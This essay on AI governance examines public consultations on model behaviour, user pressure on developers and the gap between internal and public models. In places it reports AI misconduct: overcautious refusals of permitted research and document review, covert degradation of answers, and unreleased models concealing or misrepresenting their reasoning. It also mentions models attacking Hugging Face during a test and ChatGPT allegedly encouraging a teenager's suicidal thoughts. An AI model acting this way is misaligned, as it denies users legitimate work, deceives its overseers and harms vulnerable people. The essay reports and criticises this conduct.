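*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) claims that NGOs were well placed to influence AI regulation around late 2022 but have since lost ground to companies and governments. It cites the California governor's veto of a broad AI safety bill after heavy lobbying, and the Trump administration's hostility to regulation. Corporate funders have also cut back, and some foundations face political pressure. About 150 organisations adopted a Google standard for communication between AI agents before any open standards body had examined it.

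These examples are plausible signs of decline, but Faveri and colleagues don't measure how influence changed over time. Google's charitable arm paid for their report, although that gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate NGOs' weakness. California passed a narrower safety law a year after the veto, and New York passed the RAISE Act. NGOs supported both laws, but so did legislators with their own reasons.

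NGOs' early influence may also have been smaller than it looked. Faveri and colleagues acknowledge that at first AI companies and NGOs both supported guardrails against the riskiest uses, and disagreed mainly about which risks and safeguards to include. Gilens called this problem "democracy by coincidence". If officials were following only the companies, NGOs would still have seemed influential while the two sides agreed, and would have seemed to lose influence once the companies changed position.

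Some technical non-profits have probably gained influence since then. METR argued in January 2025 that models could be dangerous before public release, so testing them only at release was too late. By September 2026, two chief executives had promised to give evaluators access during development. The Hugging Face attack probably did more to persuade them than any paper, but METR and Apollo had a proposal ready and the skills to carry it out.

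Groups concerned with discrimination or workers' rights have had less success with developers. The final EU code left large-scale discrimination off its compulsory list, and OpenAI's four assessors are concentrating on alignment, monitoring and safeguards. But not all NGOs have lost influence. Developers now give some of them offices and laptops, though mostly to study risks the developers already say they want to understand.

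## Can users and the public change how a deployed model behaves?

METR's researchers have laptops and office space inside Anthropic, while most people who use Claude or ChatGPT have access only through a chat window. Users can answer a survey if the developer runs one, or they can complain, cancel or sue on their own initiative. Developers have changed deployed models after both kinds of input, but the complaints have had clearer results than the surveys.

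### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public participation in technology, let members of the public write a model's principles. The two organizations built on Constitutional AI, which Anthropic had introduced the year before. In this training method, the developer writes a list of principles called a constitution. An AI model then picks which of two possible responses better fits a principle, and the developer uses these choices to train the final model.

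For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, and participants normally had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one.

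The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. It also removed some requests that a constitution could not deliver, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity.

Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The team scored each statement $s$ by multiplying together the estimated chance that a random member of each group would agree with it:

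$$\text{score}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B})$$

If 95 per cent of the larger group agreed with a statement but only 60 per cent of the smaller group did, the statement would score 0.57. It would have missed the 0.723 cut-off, even though more than 80 per cent of all participants might have supported it.

The team took the highest-scoring statements until the public constitution had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's standard constitution, because they hoped a similar length would make training more likely to work. Researchers then merged overlapping statements and turned them into instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

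*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) considers this a promising route to more democratic AI but objects that it is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers this objection because a small group could block a statement that a large one liked. But it protects only the groups that the software finds. If a minority made up 5 per cent of each group and all its members rejected a statement, the statement could still score about 0.90. A religious or disabled minority could easily be spread across the groups in this way.

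### What the public's model did differently

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and one on the standard constitution, and kept everything else the same. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and wrote more about what a model should do than about what it should avoid.

The two models performed almost equally on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness but slightly preferred the standard model on harmlessness, a difference that was barely statistically significant. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the standard model refused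 to answer.

These results make it plausible that the public's principles changed the model's behaviour, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed them. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows a particular principle. It also cited earlier work which found that specific principles control fine details of behaviour better than a few general ones do. A general principle such as "Be respectful" is easy to agree on, but it may not settle what a model should say to a user who insults it. Huang and colleagues also left the model to handle conflicts between principles, although people with the same list of values may disagree mainly about which should take priority.

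When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, on understanding and adapting to people with disabilities. No later Claude model is publicly known to have used a constitution that the public voted on. In January 2026, Anthropic published a very different constitution for Claude that it wrote itself.

The participants could propose principles the researchers had not thought of, so they had some control over the agenda. But the researchers asked the question, moderated the replies and set the cut-off, and Anthropic decided what went into its products. Participants could choose how a chatbot should behave, but not whether the company should release it.

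### OpenAI and Microsoft ask for opinions

OpenAI's similar document, the Model Spec, sets out how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. Its *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reported another exercise with roughly 1,000 participants living in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

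OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, with four possible responses to each. Participants ranked the responses and explained their choices, without being asked to read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and compared the two rankings.

The participants and the AI ranker agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

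The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If it measures agreement on pairs of responses, random guessing would score 50 per cent. The ranker was also trained on human preference data, which may have biased its interpretation of the Model Spec towards the participants' views. OpenAI acknowledged that this training probably affected the ranker and that a different model might interpret the document differently.

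OpenAI used a researcher and an automated system to turn the disagreements into proposed changes, which it then reviewed internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected others for principled or practical reasons. Some of the adopted changes only clarified what OpenAI already intended. The company said it was less likely to change its highest-level rules, which neither users nor businesses building on its models can override.

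OpenAI had some good reasons not to follow the participants' preferences automatically. Participants gave their preferences on individual prompts, so they weren't necessarily weighing the risk that looser rules would help someone run targeted political persuasion on a huge scale. Someone who favoured allowing erotica had not necessarily thought about children's safety or emotional dependence. But OpenAI could have raised these risks with the participants and asked again. It also didn't ask them whether its final proposals reflected what they meant.

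OpenAI therefore chose the prompts, wrote or generated the responses and decided which conclusions to accept. Participants had less control over the agenda than in Anthropic's experiment, although they could write their own criteria for judging responses. OpenAI published the data, so outsiders can check part of its reasoning. OpenAI later said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was still investing in collective alignment.

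Microsoft tried an open consultation instead of a survey. On 14 September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for the AI models it builds itself. The draft was about 15,000 words long, and Microsoft had consulted business leaders and experts in law, ethics and philosophy, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft joins AI firms calling for caution with cutting-edge models*. The public had six weeks to comment. According to NDTV's *Microsoft Unveils Draft AI Code Emphasising Human Control And Shutdown*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said the open questions included whether an AI should respect a user's boundaries and how it should treat someone in a sensitive state.

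The draft already took firm positions on other questions, stating that Microsoft's AI is not conscious and rejecting legal personhood and rights for models. Two days later Suleyman criticised Anthropic's constitution for treating Claude's moral status as a serious question, and called for "urgent public debate", according to The Tribune's *Will have disastrous impact on humanity* (2026). People could presumably disagree with Microsoft's position in their comments, but Microsoft would decide whether to reconsider it.

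Microsoft plans to use the finished code in training from 2027. By early December it had apparently not published a response to the comments or a revised draft, so it is too early to say whether the consultation changed anything. Microsoft could make this much easier to judge by listing the main proposals and explaining why it accepted or rejected each one.

### How the AI Pluralism Index scores developers

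The AI Pluralism Index rewards companies for publishing that kind of response. Mushkani scores AI producers from 0 to 1 on participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability, weighted equally. A company can earn credit for an advisory body that publishes its minutes, for example, or for an appeals process with deadlines. It gets no credit for private assurances or for documents that only people who have signed a confidentiality agreement can read.

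Often there is no public evidence either way. The index handles this by calculating three scores. One averages only the indicators for which evidence exists, and the others count every unknown as 0 or as 1. If the known indicators average $s$ and make up a share $C$ of the total, the lowest and highest possible scores for one category are:

$$\text{low} = sC \qquad\qquad \text{high} = sC + (1 - C)$$

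In the pilot, which used evidence up to September 2025, OpenAI scored highest at 0.32, followed by Anthropic at 0.20. Google DeepMind, Mistral and Stability AI scored between 0.15 and 0.17, and Meta about 0.14. Each score is an average of only the indicators with evidence, which were about 40 per cent of the total for OpenAI, 28 per cent for Anthropic and roughly 18 per cent for a typical producer.

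The index shows that the public could check very little about either OpenAI or Anthropic, and the missing evidence makes their ranking very uncertain. If each company's evidence were spread evenly across the four categories, OpenAI's true score could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.73, and Anthropic's from about 0.06 to 0.78. The index therefore can't establish that OpenAI was more pluralist than Anthropic.

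More documents would narrow these ranges but couldn't show who had influence. A company could record that it accepted a suggestion it had already planned to adopt, or drop a feature after a private complaint and publish nothing. Mushkani acknowledges that the index relies heavily on material in English and that companies might game it by publishing documents that don't reflect what they do. The index also predates Microsoft's consultation and the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI.

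### GPT-4o comes back for six months

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many users complained on Reddit and X. Some had built working habits around GPT-4o, and others missed its warmer tone or had become emotionally attached to it.

Sam Altman said the next day that paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. Within a week, all paying users could select it from the menu again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. OpenAI also said it would make GPT-5 warmer. Users almost certainly caused the reversal, since OpenAI had just withdrawn the model and no regulator or court had asked for its return.

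On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving people who used the model every day only two weeks' notice. It went ahead with the removal despite renewed protests. OpenAI said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. If the figure included users on the free plan, who could not choose GPT-4o, it also understated demand.

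OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped the personality of later models and the options for customising them. This might matter more than the extra six months, but it is harder to check because OpenAI already had commercial reasons to make its newer models pleasant to use.

### Researchers object to hidden changes in Fable

In 2026 Anthropic was criticized for a policy that could make some of Fable's responses worse, without notice, when a user appeared to be using the model to train a competing AI system. Anthropic changed course after many researchers objected, as Konwinski recounted later the same month in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*.

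Secrecy was the main problem. If a model openly refuses to help, a researcher can use another one. But if it quietly gives her worse code, she may conclude that her own idea doesn't work and publish a false result. She also has no reason to complain about a change she can't see, so users and the public can influence such a policy only after someone discovers or discloses it.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, thinks the reversal didn't fix the bigger problem, which is that Anthropic wrongly assumed it was entitled to make this decision at all. He wants a well-funded research commons, shared by universities and companies, so that scientists don't need a private developer's permission to work on advanced models.

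Anthropic had reason to worry that rivals would distill its models, but it could have protected them openly, by refusing requests or closing accounts. This makes the researchers' objection to secrecy stronger than an objection to any restriction at all would have been. There is little public evidence that they gained a say in which kinds of research Anthropic restricts.

### The Raine family's lawsuit

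On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. His parents alleged that OpenAI had designed the model to foster emotional dependence, and that ChatGPT had encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts instead of getting him help. They asked for damages and a court order requiring safeguards, including parental controls.

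OpenAI acknowledged the same day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later it promised parental controls within a month, and introduced them on 29 September. A parent could link their account to a teenager's, block ChatGPT during set hours and switch off some features. OpenAI could also alert the parent if it detected signs of acute distress. OpenAI later denied legal responsibility for Adam's death.

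No judge had ordered these changes. The lawsuit probably affected their timing, because OpenAI made its promise within a week and the controls matched part of what the family wanted. But OpenAI was already working on safeguards, and state attorneys general were pressing AI companies about children's safety. The controls depend on a parent knowing about them and a teenager agreeing to link accounts, so they might not have helped in a case like Adam's.

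Many of the users who had campaigned for GPT-4o valued the warmth and constant encouragement that the Raine family considered dangerous. OpenAI had restored the model less than three weeks before the lawsuit because its fans were unhappy. A developer that responds to users can therefore still fail to protect them, especially when the users who complain are not the ones at greatest risk.

### Speed, scale and durability

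| Source of pressure | Time to the first known change | Who was affected | How long the change lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Under five months from publication | Users of Claude 3, through one principle | Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026 |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | Changes promised for the next Model Spec | Potentially all users of OpenAI's models | Unclear, as OpenAI often revises the document |
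| Microsoft's consultation | None known | Users of Microsoft's future models | Too early to say |
| Complaints about GPT-4o | One day | Paying ChatGPT users | Six months |
| Complaints about Fable | Less than a month | Researchers whose work triggered the policy | No return to the old policy is known |
| The Raine lawsuit | About five weeks to parental controls | Families that link their accounts | No withdrawal of the controls is known |

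Uninvited pressure worked faster in these cases, partly because the demands were simpler. OpenAI still had GPT-4o and only had to offer it again. The public consultations produced hundreds of suggestions, some of them contradictory, and somebody had to turn these into rules that a model could learn. The cases of uninvited pressure are also well-known successes. Most complaints that achieve nothing get little attention, so the table can't show how often complaining works.

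The consultations could affect many more people than parental controls, which help a family only after someone turns them on. A single change to the Model Spec might alter how a model answers hundreds of millions of users, most of whom will never know a survey took place.

How long a change lasts seems to depend on how hard it is for the company to undo. GPT-4o became easier to withdraw as its users moved to newer models. OpenAI would find it much harder to remove parental controls, because another grieving family could point to the decision in court. Companies also can't withdraw from a law as they can from a promise on social media, and in October 2025 California passed one that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and lets people harmed by violations sue.

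### Are customers heard more than other people?

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation that gets worse by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining, which he called voice. A paying customer can do both, and the possibility of exit gives the company a reason to listen to the complaint. Someone who has never used ChatGPT can complain but has no subscription to cancel, and so lacks that leverage.

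The GPT-4o case fits this well, since OpenAI restored the model only for paying users. The researchers who objected to Anthropic's policy had a different advantage, because they could explain exactly what was wrong with it and had colleagues whom Anthropic might want to hire or sell to. A freelance translator whose clients have switched to Claude has neither advantage, even though the model may have affected her more than it affected most of its users.

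But customers don't always get what they want, and they aren't the only people who can. OpenAI eventually withdrew GPT-4o from people who were still paying to use it. It also introduced something the Raines had asked for, though they were suing over harm to their son rather than over a product they had bought for themselves. They could sue because they had suffered a specific loss and could trace it to conversations their son had left behind. Such a case is much harder to bring over a harm spread thinly across millions of people, or one that nobody can link to a particular model.

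People who don't use a product may need a government to act for them, as the women and children whose images Grok altered did. Voters can also express their dislike of AI at elections, but developers can rarely tell from a vote which behaviour to change.

Consultations could reach these people more directly, because a developer can invite anyone. In practice, their designs have favoured people who already know something about AI. Anthropic's experiment excluded Americans unfamiliar with generative AI, at a time when only 58 per cent had heard of ChatGPT. OpenAI's survey excluded people who couldn't read English, although its models answer questions in many other languages. Anyone could comment on Microsoft's draft, but reading all 15,000 words takes about an hour, which is easier for a company or campaign group that can pay someone to do it than for a night-shift nurse.

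## Does restricting access make AI governance less pluralist?

When a developer restricts a model's release, most people can't threaten to cancel a subscription or to sue over their own conversations with it. They can still influence developers in other ways, such as voting against a data centre, so it isn't obvious how much influence they lose.

The case that restriction makes governance less pluralist consists of four separate claims:

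- Outsiders lose first-hand knowledge. A journalist who can't try a model has to rely on what its developer and a few chosen testers say about it.
- Outsiders lose the best models' help with their own work. A campaign group may have to analyse a long bill with a weaker model than the company lobbying on it.
- Outsiders come to depend on whoever grants access. A laboratory that criticises a developer may lose the access its work needs.
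- Outsiders learn too late to mobilise. By the time the public hears about a dangerous ability, the developer may have been using it for months.

Howard (2023) set out much of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, which opposed early proposals to license powerful models. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can build a computer that can't be used to write a blackmail letter. A regulator who insists on safe models must therefore limit the public to a narrow service built on the full model. The developer's staff can still retrain the full model, study its weights and use it to build the next one faster, so their lead grows. Even the government then knows less than the companies it is supposed to regulate.

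The argument is weakest where it assumes that a law must guarantee safety. A law can require that risk be reduced without requiring that it be eliminated, and Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. Howard also expected that excluded organisations could train their own models for about $100 million, but Konwinski now puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. He adds that universities can hardly get access to the most advanced systems, although those systems grew out of university research. He calls this a "permissioned frontier", where taking part depends on a few people at a few companies.

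### The model access gap

Cleo Nardo's *Model access for third-parties* (2026), a forum post written around the end of June, tries to estimate how much help outsiders lose with their own work because of the model access gap. This gap is the difference between the models available to a developer's staff and those available to outsiders. Nardo's "outsiders" are safety researchers, auditors, grantmakers and others trying to make AI go well. The post sets aside the general public, rival developers and governments, so its estimates apply more directly to a limited set of organisations than to voters.

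Nardo lists five causes, starting with the one likely to matter most:

1. Non-release: the developer never releases its best model, or gives it only to partners such as the military.
2. Delay: staff use a model for months before outsiders can.
3. Safeguards: outsiders get a model with refusals and filters that don't apply to staff.
4. Cost: outsiders can't afford to use a model as heavily as staff do, or they reach a limit on how much they may use it.
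5. Elicitation techniques: staff can fine-tune a model, or build software around it, to get better results on their own tasks.

Nardo thought it plausible that the current generation of models would be the last that anyone could buy, and put the chance at perhaps 10 per cent when a reader questioned this. Anthropic has since put a later version of Fable on sale, so it hasn't happened so far. But *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between what the models can do and what people can control. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes a middle course, in which developers would offer the models for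 business, scientific and mathematical applications but not release their full abilities to the public.

The reader who questioned the forecast couldn't see how developers would keep growing their revenue without selling better models. Others suggested that developers could sell existing models to more customers, give investors private demonstrations or take government money. Developers could also keep training smaller models on the largest model's answers. The public would then get better and cheaper products every year but never the best model, and many customers might not notice.

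Nardo expects public models to lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. Nardo thinks this delay will probably grow because governments are slow to review models and more capable models need more safeguards. Developers' need for revenue gives them a reason to release models sooner.

Nardo's post said that no safety researchers seemed to be complaining about refusals, but several then did so in the comments. One reported that cyber filters had become a huge problem for research on keeping untrustworthy AI under control. A strategy researcher at Forethought, which studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, said that Fable often refused even to help review documents. A user who wanted to train small experimental models gave up after a few refusals, partly because they feared that Fable would secretly sabotage the requests it accepted. But another user had put about 2 million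 tokens of similar work (equivalent to roughly 1.5 million English words) through Fable in an evening without trouble. These few anecdotes, from people who chose to comment, suggest that the filters were inconsistent, but they don't show how much research the filters stopped.

Nardo is less worried about cost, arguing that philanthropists could spend billions of dollars on AI for outside groups if developers sold it to them without a markup. Philanthropists may do this for AI safety organisations, which have wealthy supporters, but they are much less likely to do it for a tenants' union.

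Nardo also expects elicitation techniques to matter little, because a model that developers have tuned for their own work should do similar work well for others. This argument applies to people who want to use the model. As one of the replies pointed out, people who want to study it need fine-tuning and access to its internal workings much more.

### How much could a delay matter?

Nardo illustrates the effect of delay with a forecast by the AI Futures Project. In that forecast, AI makes software research at the leading developer 84 times faster by February 2029 than it would be without AI. The speed-up is 9-fold for outsiders whose best model is three months behind, and 3.3-fold for those six months behind. Work that would take a year without AI would then take the leading developer about four days, outsiders three months behind about six weeks, and outsiders six months behind nearly four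 months.

The figures for outsiders come from the same forecast, read at earlier dates. The gap is so large because the speed-up grows at an accelerating rate. It increases by a factor of 2.7 between August and November 2028, by about 9 over the next three months and by about 20 over the three months after that, reaching 1,700 in May 2029. The same three-month delay therefore leaves outsiders further behind at later dates.

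Nardo warns that these figures probably overestimate the gap, because outsiders will mostly do work that AI speeds up less than software research. The figures are also very sensitive to timing. If progress ran only three months behind the forecast, insiders would have a 9-fold speed-up in February 2029.

A simpler example assumes steady growth. Suppose the length of the tasks that the best models can do, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. With a lag of $L$ months, insiders' models can then do tasks that are longer by a factor of

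$$2^{L/4}$$

| Lag | Factor | Outsiders' limit when insiders' models can do 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 9.5 hours |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 5.7 hours |
| 12 months | 8 | 2 hours |

Under this assumption, a given lag always means being behind by the same factor, whereas in the AI Futures forecast that factor keeps growing. People disagree about how urgent the model access gap is in large part because they expect different kinds of growth.

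Neither set of numbers measures political influence. An organisation whose work consists of one-hour tasks gains little from a model that can do 16-hour ones. Other people's attention also limits what better analysis can achieve, since a senator with ten minutes for AI won't read eight times as many memos. Some sources of influence have little to do with analysis. A union can strike, a voter can vote and a harmed family can sue, whichever model they use.

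Analysis can matter a lot when time is short. If a regulator gives the public six weeks to comment on a technical rule, a group with a better AI model might find a loophole that others would find only after the deadline. A large gap in model access would therefore hurt a small research group that has only analysis to offer much more than a movement with a million members.

### What outsiders could still do in 2026

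The loss of first-hand knowledge is the best documented of the four. Business Today, summarising Mills's report, says the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are far more capable than the public ones, and that some conceal their reasoning or give misleading explanations of it. Almost nobody outside the two companies can check this. A few embedded evaluators can check parts of it, but they can't publish everything.

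Outsiders can sometimes check a model's work without access to the model. Daily Sabah reports that a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, with help from an unreleased version of Claude. Any competent specialist can look for errors in a proof. But nobody can establish from a model's good work that it deceives its supervisors, so restricting access hides a model's faults more than its achievements.

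The claim that outsiders learn too late has less support, at least for politicians. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* describes people reacting quickly to Mills's report, though they had presumably never used the models. Representative Greg Casar of Texas urged fellow Democrats to prioritize oversight of AI laboratories and wanted the public to hear directly from the worried employees. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it indefensible to wait until next year to act. Yahoo Finance reported that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price before trading opened that day, although there could have been other reasons for the fall.

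These people could react because employees talked to a reporter. The commentator Andrew Curran wrote that people he knew at the laboratories had started to change their attitudes in June, as they saw what internal models could do. If he is right, lawmakers got this account about five months after some insiders became alarmed. Over a thousand employees had publicly asked in July for a way to slow development, so insiders weren't completely silent in the meantime. It is too early to say whether the November reaction will change any decision.

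The evidence on dependence is mixed. India's cybersecurity agency had to rely on a model that others could withdraw, and some evaluators held back requests they could have made, but others criticised developers openly and kept their access. Outsiders may also lose help with their own work. Researchers described refusals and delays, but nobody has shown that a group lost a political dispute because its opponent had a better model, so that part of the case is still a prediction. If the gap grows, the prediction may become easier to test, but the problem would also be harder to address.

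### The case for restriction

Restricting access can prevent harm, which is why Anthropic limited Mythos Preview. If a model can find serious flaws in every major operating system, selling it to everyone includes selling it to extortionists, who could use it to shut down a hospital's computers. Equal access to the model would not help that hospital's patients. A severe enough attack might also lead governments to take emergency powers that exclude far more people than restricting access to selected partners does.

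Howard replies that most people aren't criminals, so wide access gives society many more defenders than attackers. This works well if defenders can act as fast as attackers. In cybersecurity they often can't, because a hospital may need months to install a security fix, while an attacker needs only one flaw. It then makes sense to give defenders access first and make others wait, but not to ban wider access permanently.

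Supporters of restriction also argue that it can move decisions from companies to accountable governments. Constantin described the American administration's role in July as a shift of power from technology companies to the state. Voters can remove a government, courts can review its actions and legislators can question its officials. A customer whom Anthropic turns down has none of these remedies against the company. Even an unattractive government adds a decision-maker that the company doesn't control.

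In 2026 this accountability was mostly potential. The executive branch officials who held the new power didn't publish the rules they were using. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the government's framework for reviewing models, while officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition from the left and the right wanted the government to publish the framework. Howard had warned in 2023 that a licensing board with the final say would be an obvious target for regulatory capture. The September report doesn't show that capture had occurred, but companies that know the rules can prepare for them and ask for changes, which gives them an advantage over smaller rivals that haven't seen the rules.

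A developer that can't sell its best model would probably also have fewer people depending on it and earn less, leaving it less to spend on lobbying and on the next model. Anthropic told Axios that it might hold back releases even when this costs it money.

But a restriction can also help a developer if it applies to its competitors. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly. He thinks many developers' fears about safety are genuine, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals and have a commercial interest in the rules. OpenAI reportedly supports a bipartisan effort in Congress to limit China's access to advanced chips, which could protect the public, OpenAI's revenue or both. To judge whether a restriction reduces a developer's power,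 it is therefore more useful to check whose models it covers than whether the developer sounds sincere.

The last argument for restriction is that wide use may create customers rather than overseers. Most people who campaigned for GPT-4o wanted their product back, not a say in what OpenAI trained next. An accountant whose office relies on Claude has a reason to oppose anything that might interrupt access to it, including a safety investigation. If hundreds of millions of people depend on a few developers, politicians may become more reluctant to act against those developers.

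This argument understates the importance of the minority of users who notice problems. The researchers who objected to Fable's hidden changes could explain what was wrong because they did the work that the changes affected. But the argument still weakens the idea that influence is proportional to the number of users. A developer could lose most of its informed critics by shutting out a few hundred researchers, but only a few of them by losing millions of casual users.

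### Would closing public access help bring about a pause?

Some people who want to pause frontier development think that closing public access would be a step towards a pause. One commenter on Nardo's post took this view but wanted safety organisations to keep their access. Closing public access might help bring about a pause because developers would have less revenue to train the next model and fewer people would depend on the technology. Investors might also conclude that AI too dangerous to sell is a bad investment.

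The investors' reaction could easily have the opposite effect. A defence ministry may see a model that is too dangerous for the public as essential, and could replace the lost revenue with public money. Development would then continue with fewer customers and more secrecy.

The main reply is that closing access would weaken public demand for a pause. Someone who watches a model do a week of their work in an afternoon may start to worry about their job, and perhaps about where the technology is heading. Without that experience, they might dismiss a warning from a developer's employee as hype, which would be a reasonable suspicion because developers have often described their models as astonishingly powerful.

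American opinion in 2026 is compatible with the reply. Most voters in the midterm exit poll were worried about AI, at a time when anyone could use a capable chatbot. But the poll doesn't show that using AI caused the worry. Voters may have been thinking about electricity bills or news of the Hugging Face attack, which they could follow without using a model.

November's events give some support to the other side. After Mills's report, the activist Melanie D'Arrigo told the companies to "pull the plug", and Neera Tanden, a former White House adviser, argued that nobody should release technology they can't control. Neither needed access to object. But politicians and activists follow AI news closely, and some of them had probably wanted more oversight already. Their reaction is weak evidence of whether people who don't follow it would believe in dangers they had never seen. A survey could test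 this by comparing people who had tried the newest models with similar people who hadn't, ideally after assigning access at random.

Restricting access could also make it harder to build public support for a pause in AI development. People who can use this year's models can see roughly how fast AI is improving. If developers sold nothing new for two years, many people might assume that progress had stopped and so see no need for a pause.

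Closing public access isn't itself a pause either, because developers could still use a restricted model to do research and build its successor. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", IBTimes UK reported. The models that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal OpenAI test, when no member of the public was using them. A pause meant to prevent that kind of accident would have to limit training and internal use, since limits on sales mostly address misuse by customers.

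### Do open weights solve the problem?

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using it after access is cut off, and Tom's Hardware notes that open-weight models can also cost less to run. It cites a September report in which Mozilla estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading closed American models by just over four months.

With the four-month doubling time assumed earlier, that lag means the best closed models can do tasks about twice as long as the best open-weight models can. This probably isn't decisive for most political work. But Mozilla presumably compared only publicly available models, since outsiders can't test the others. If internal models are another three to six months ahead, as Nardo supposes, the total lag is seven to ten months, and internal models can do tasks about 3.4 to 5.7 times as long. Restricting access could also lengthen the lag, because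 some open-weight developers may be learning from closed models' answers, which they couldn't do if they lost access to the best closed models.

*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) explains why users of open-weight models still depend on the companies that make them. Some licences are restrictive. Companies with more than 700 million users couldn't use Meta's Llama models for free, and the licence for the versions Foster examined forbade using Llama's answers to train other language models. Some large developers publish only old or small versions of their models. Google's Gemma and the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 were lightweight versions of the companies' main models, and xAI published Grok-1 when it was already out of date.

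Foster's most important point is that few companies publish their training data or explain in detail how they built a model. Without this information, users can adjust the model they have but can't easily understand it fully or build the next one themselves.

Users who lack the computing power to run a large model have to rent it, often from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which all have stakes in frontier developers. Foster describes how Amazon lets customers switch easily between several companies' models while it keeps control of the infrastructure they run on. Customers therefore have more choice of model than of infrastructure provider. Costs can fall, though, as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published methods that reduce the computing power needed to run its models.

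Companies also have commercial reasons for publishing weights. Mark Zuckerberg has said that open software often becomes an industry standard, which makes it easier for Meta to add new inventions to its products. Google gained customers for its specialised chips by giving away TensorFlow, a popular toolkit for building AI. Foster criticises these companies' power but thinks their competition for technological leadership still benefits others. Those benefits could end if publishing weights no longer served the companies' commercial interests.

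Open weights also remove the single party that outsiders can hold responsible. The Raine family could sue OpenAI, and Malaysia could bargain with xAI, because each company controlled its chatbot and could change it for everyone. If someone strips the safeguards out of an open-weight model and offers it to teenagers through an anonymous website, the original developer can't repair that copy, and a grieving family may never find out who runs the site.

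Howard would regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the development of models, just as the law usually punishes people who misuse a tool and not its maker. This works fairly well for a bank or a hospital, which can be identified and has something to lose, but badly for anonymous users and for harms so large that punishing someone afterwards does little to make up for them.

Open weights improve pluralism in one respect and damage it in another. Many independent groups can decide how a model behaves on their own computers, and a group that one developer refuses can use an open model instead. But a regulator or court that wants to change how the model behaves for everybody has nobody to give the order to. Open weights are most useful as a fallback for outsiders who fear losing access, and do much less for people who might be harmed by somebody else's use of AI.

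### Will the gap close by itself?

Restricting access matters less if weaker models are bound to catch up, because it then only delays wide access. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that weaker models will catch up, even if the richest developers keep increasing their spending exponentially.

Their argument is about diminishing returns. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its loss is a measure of how badly it predicts. Loss falls as developers use more computing power, $C$, roughly according to

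$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

The loss cannot fall below 1.7, however much computing is used. Each tenfold increase in computing removes about 30 per cent of the loss above that level, so the first increase reduces the loss by much more than the fifth.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a leading developer with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000 on training. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms make that computing 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer's effective computing therefore grows about 4-fold a year. The leader also increases its spending about 3.6-fold each year, so its effective computing grows about 14-fold.

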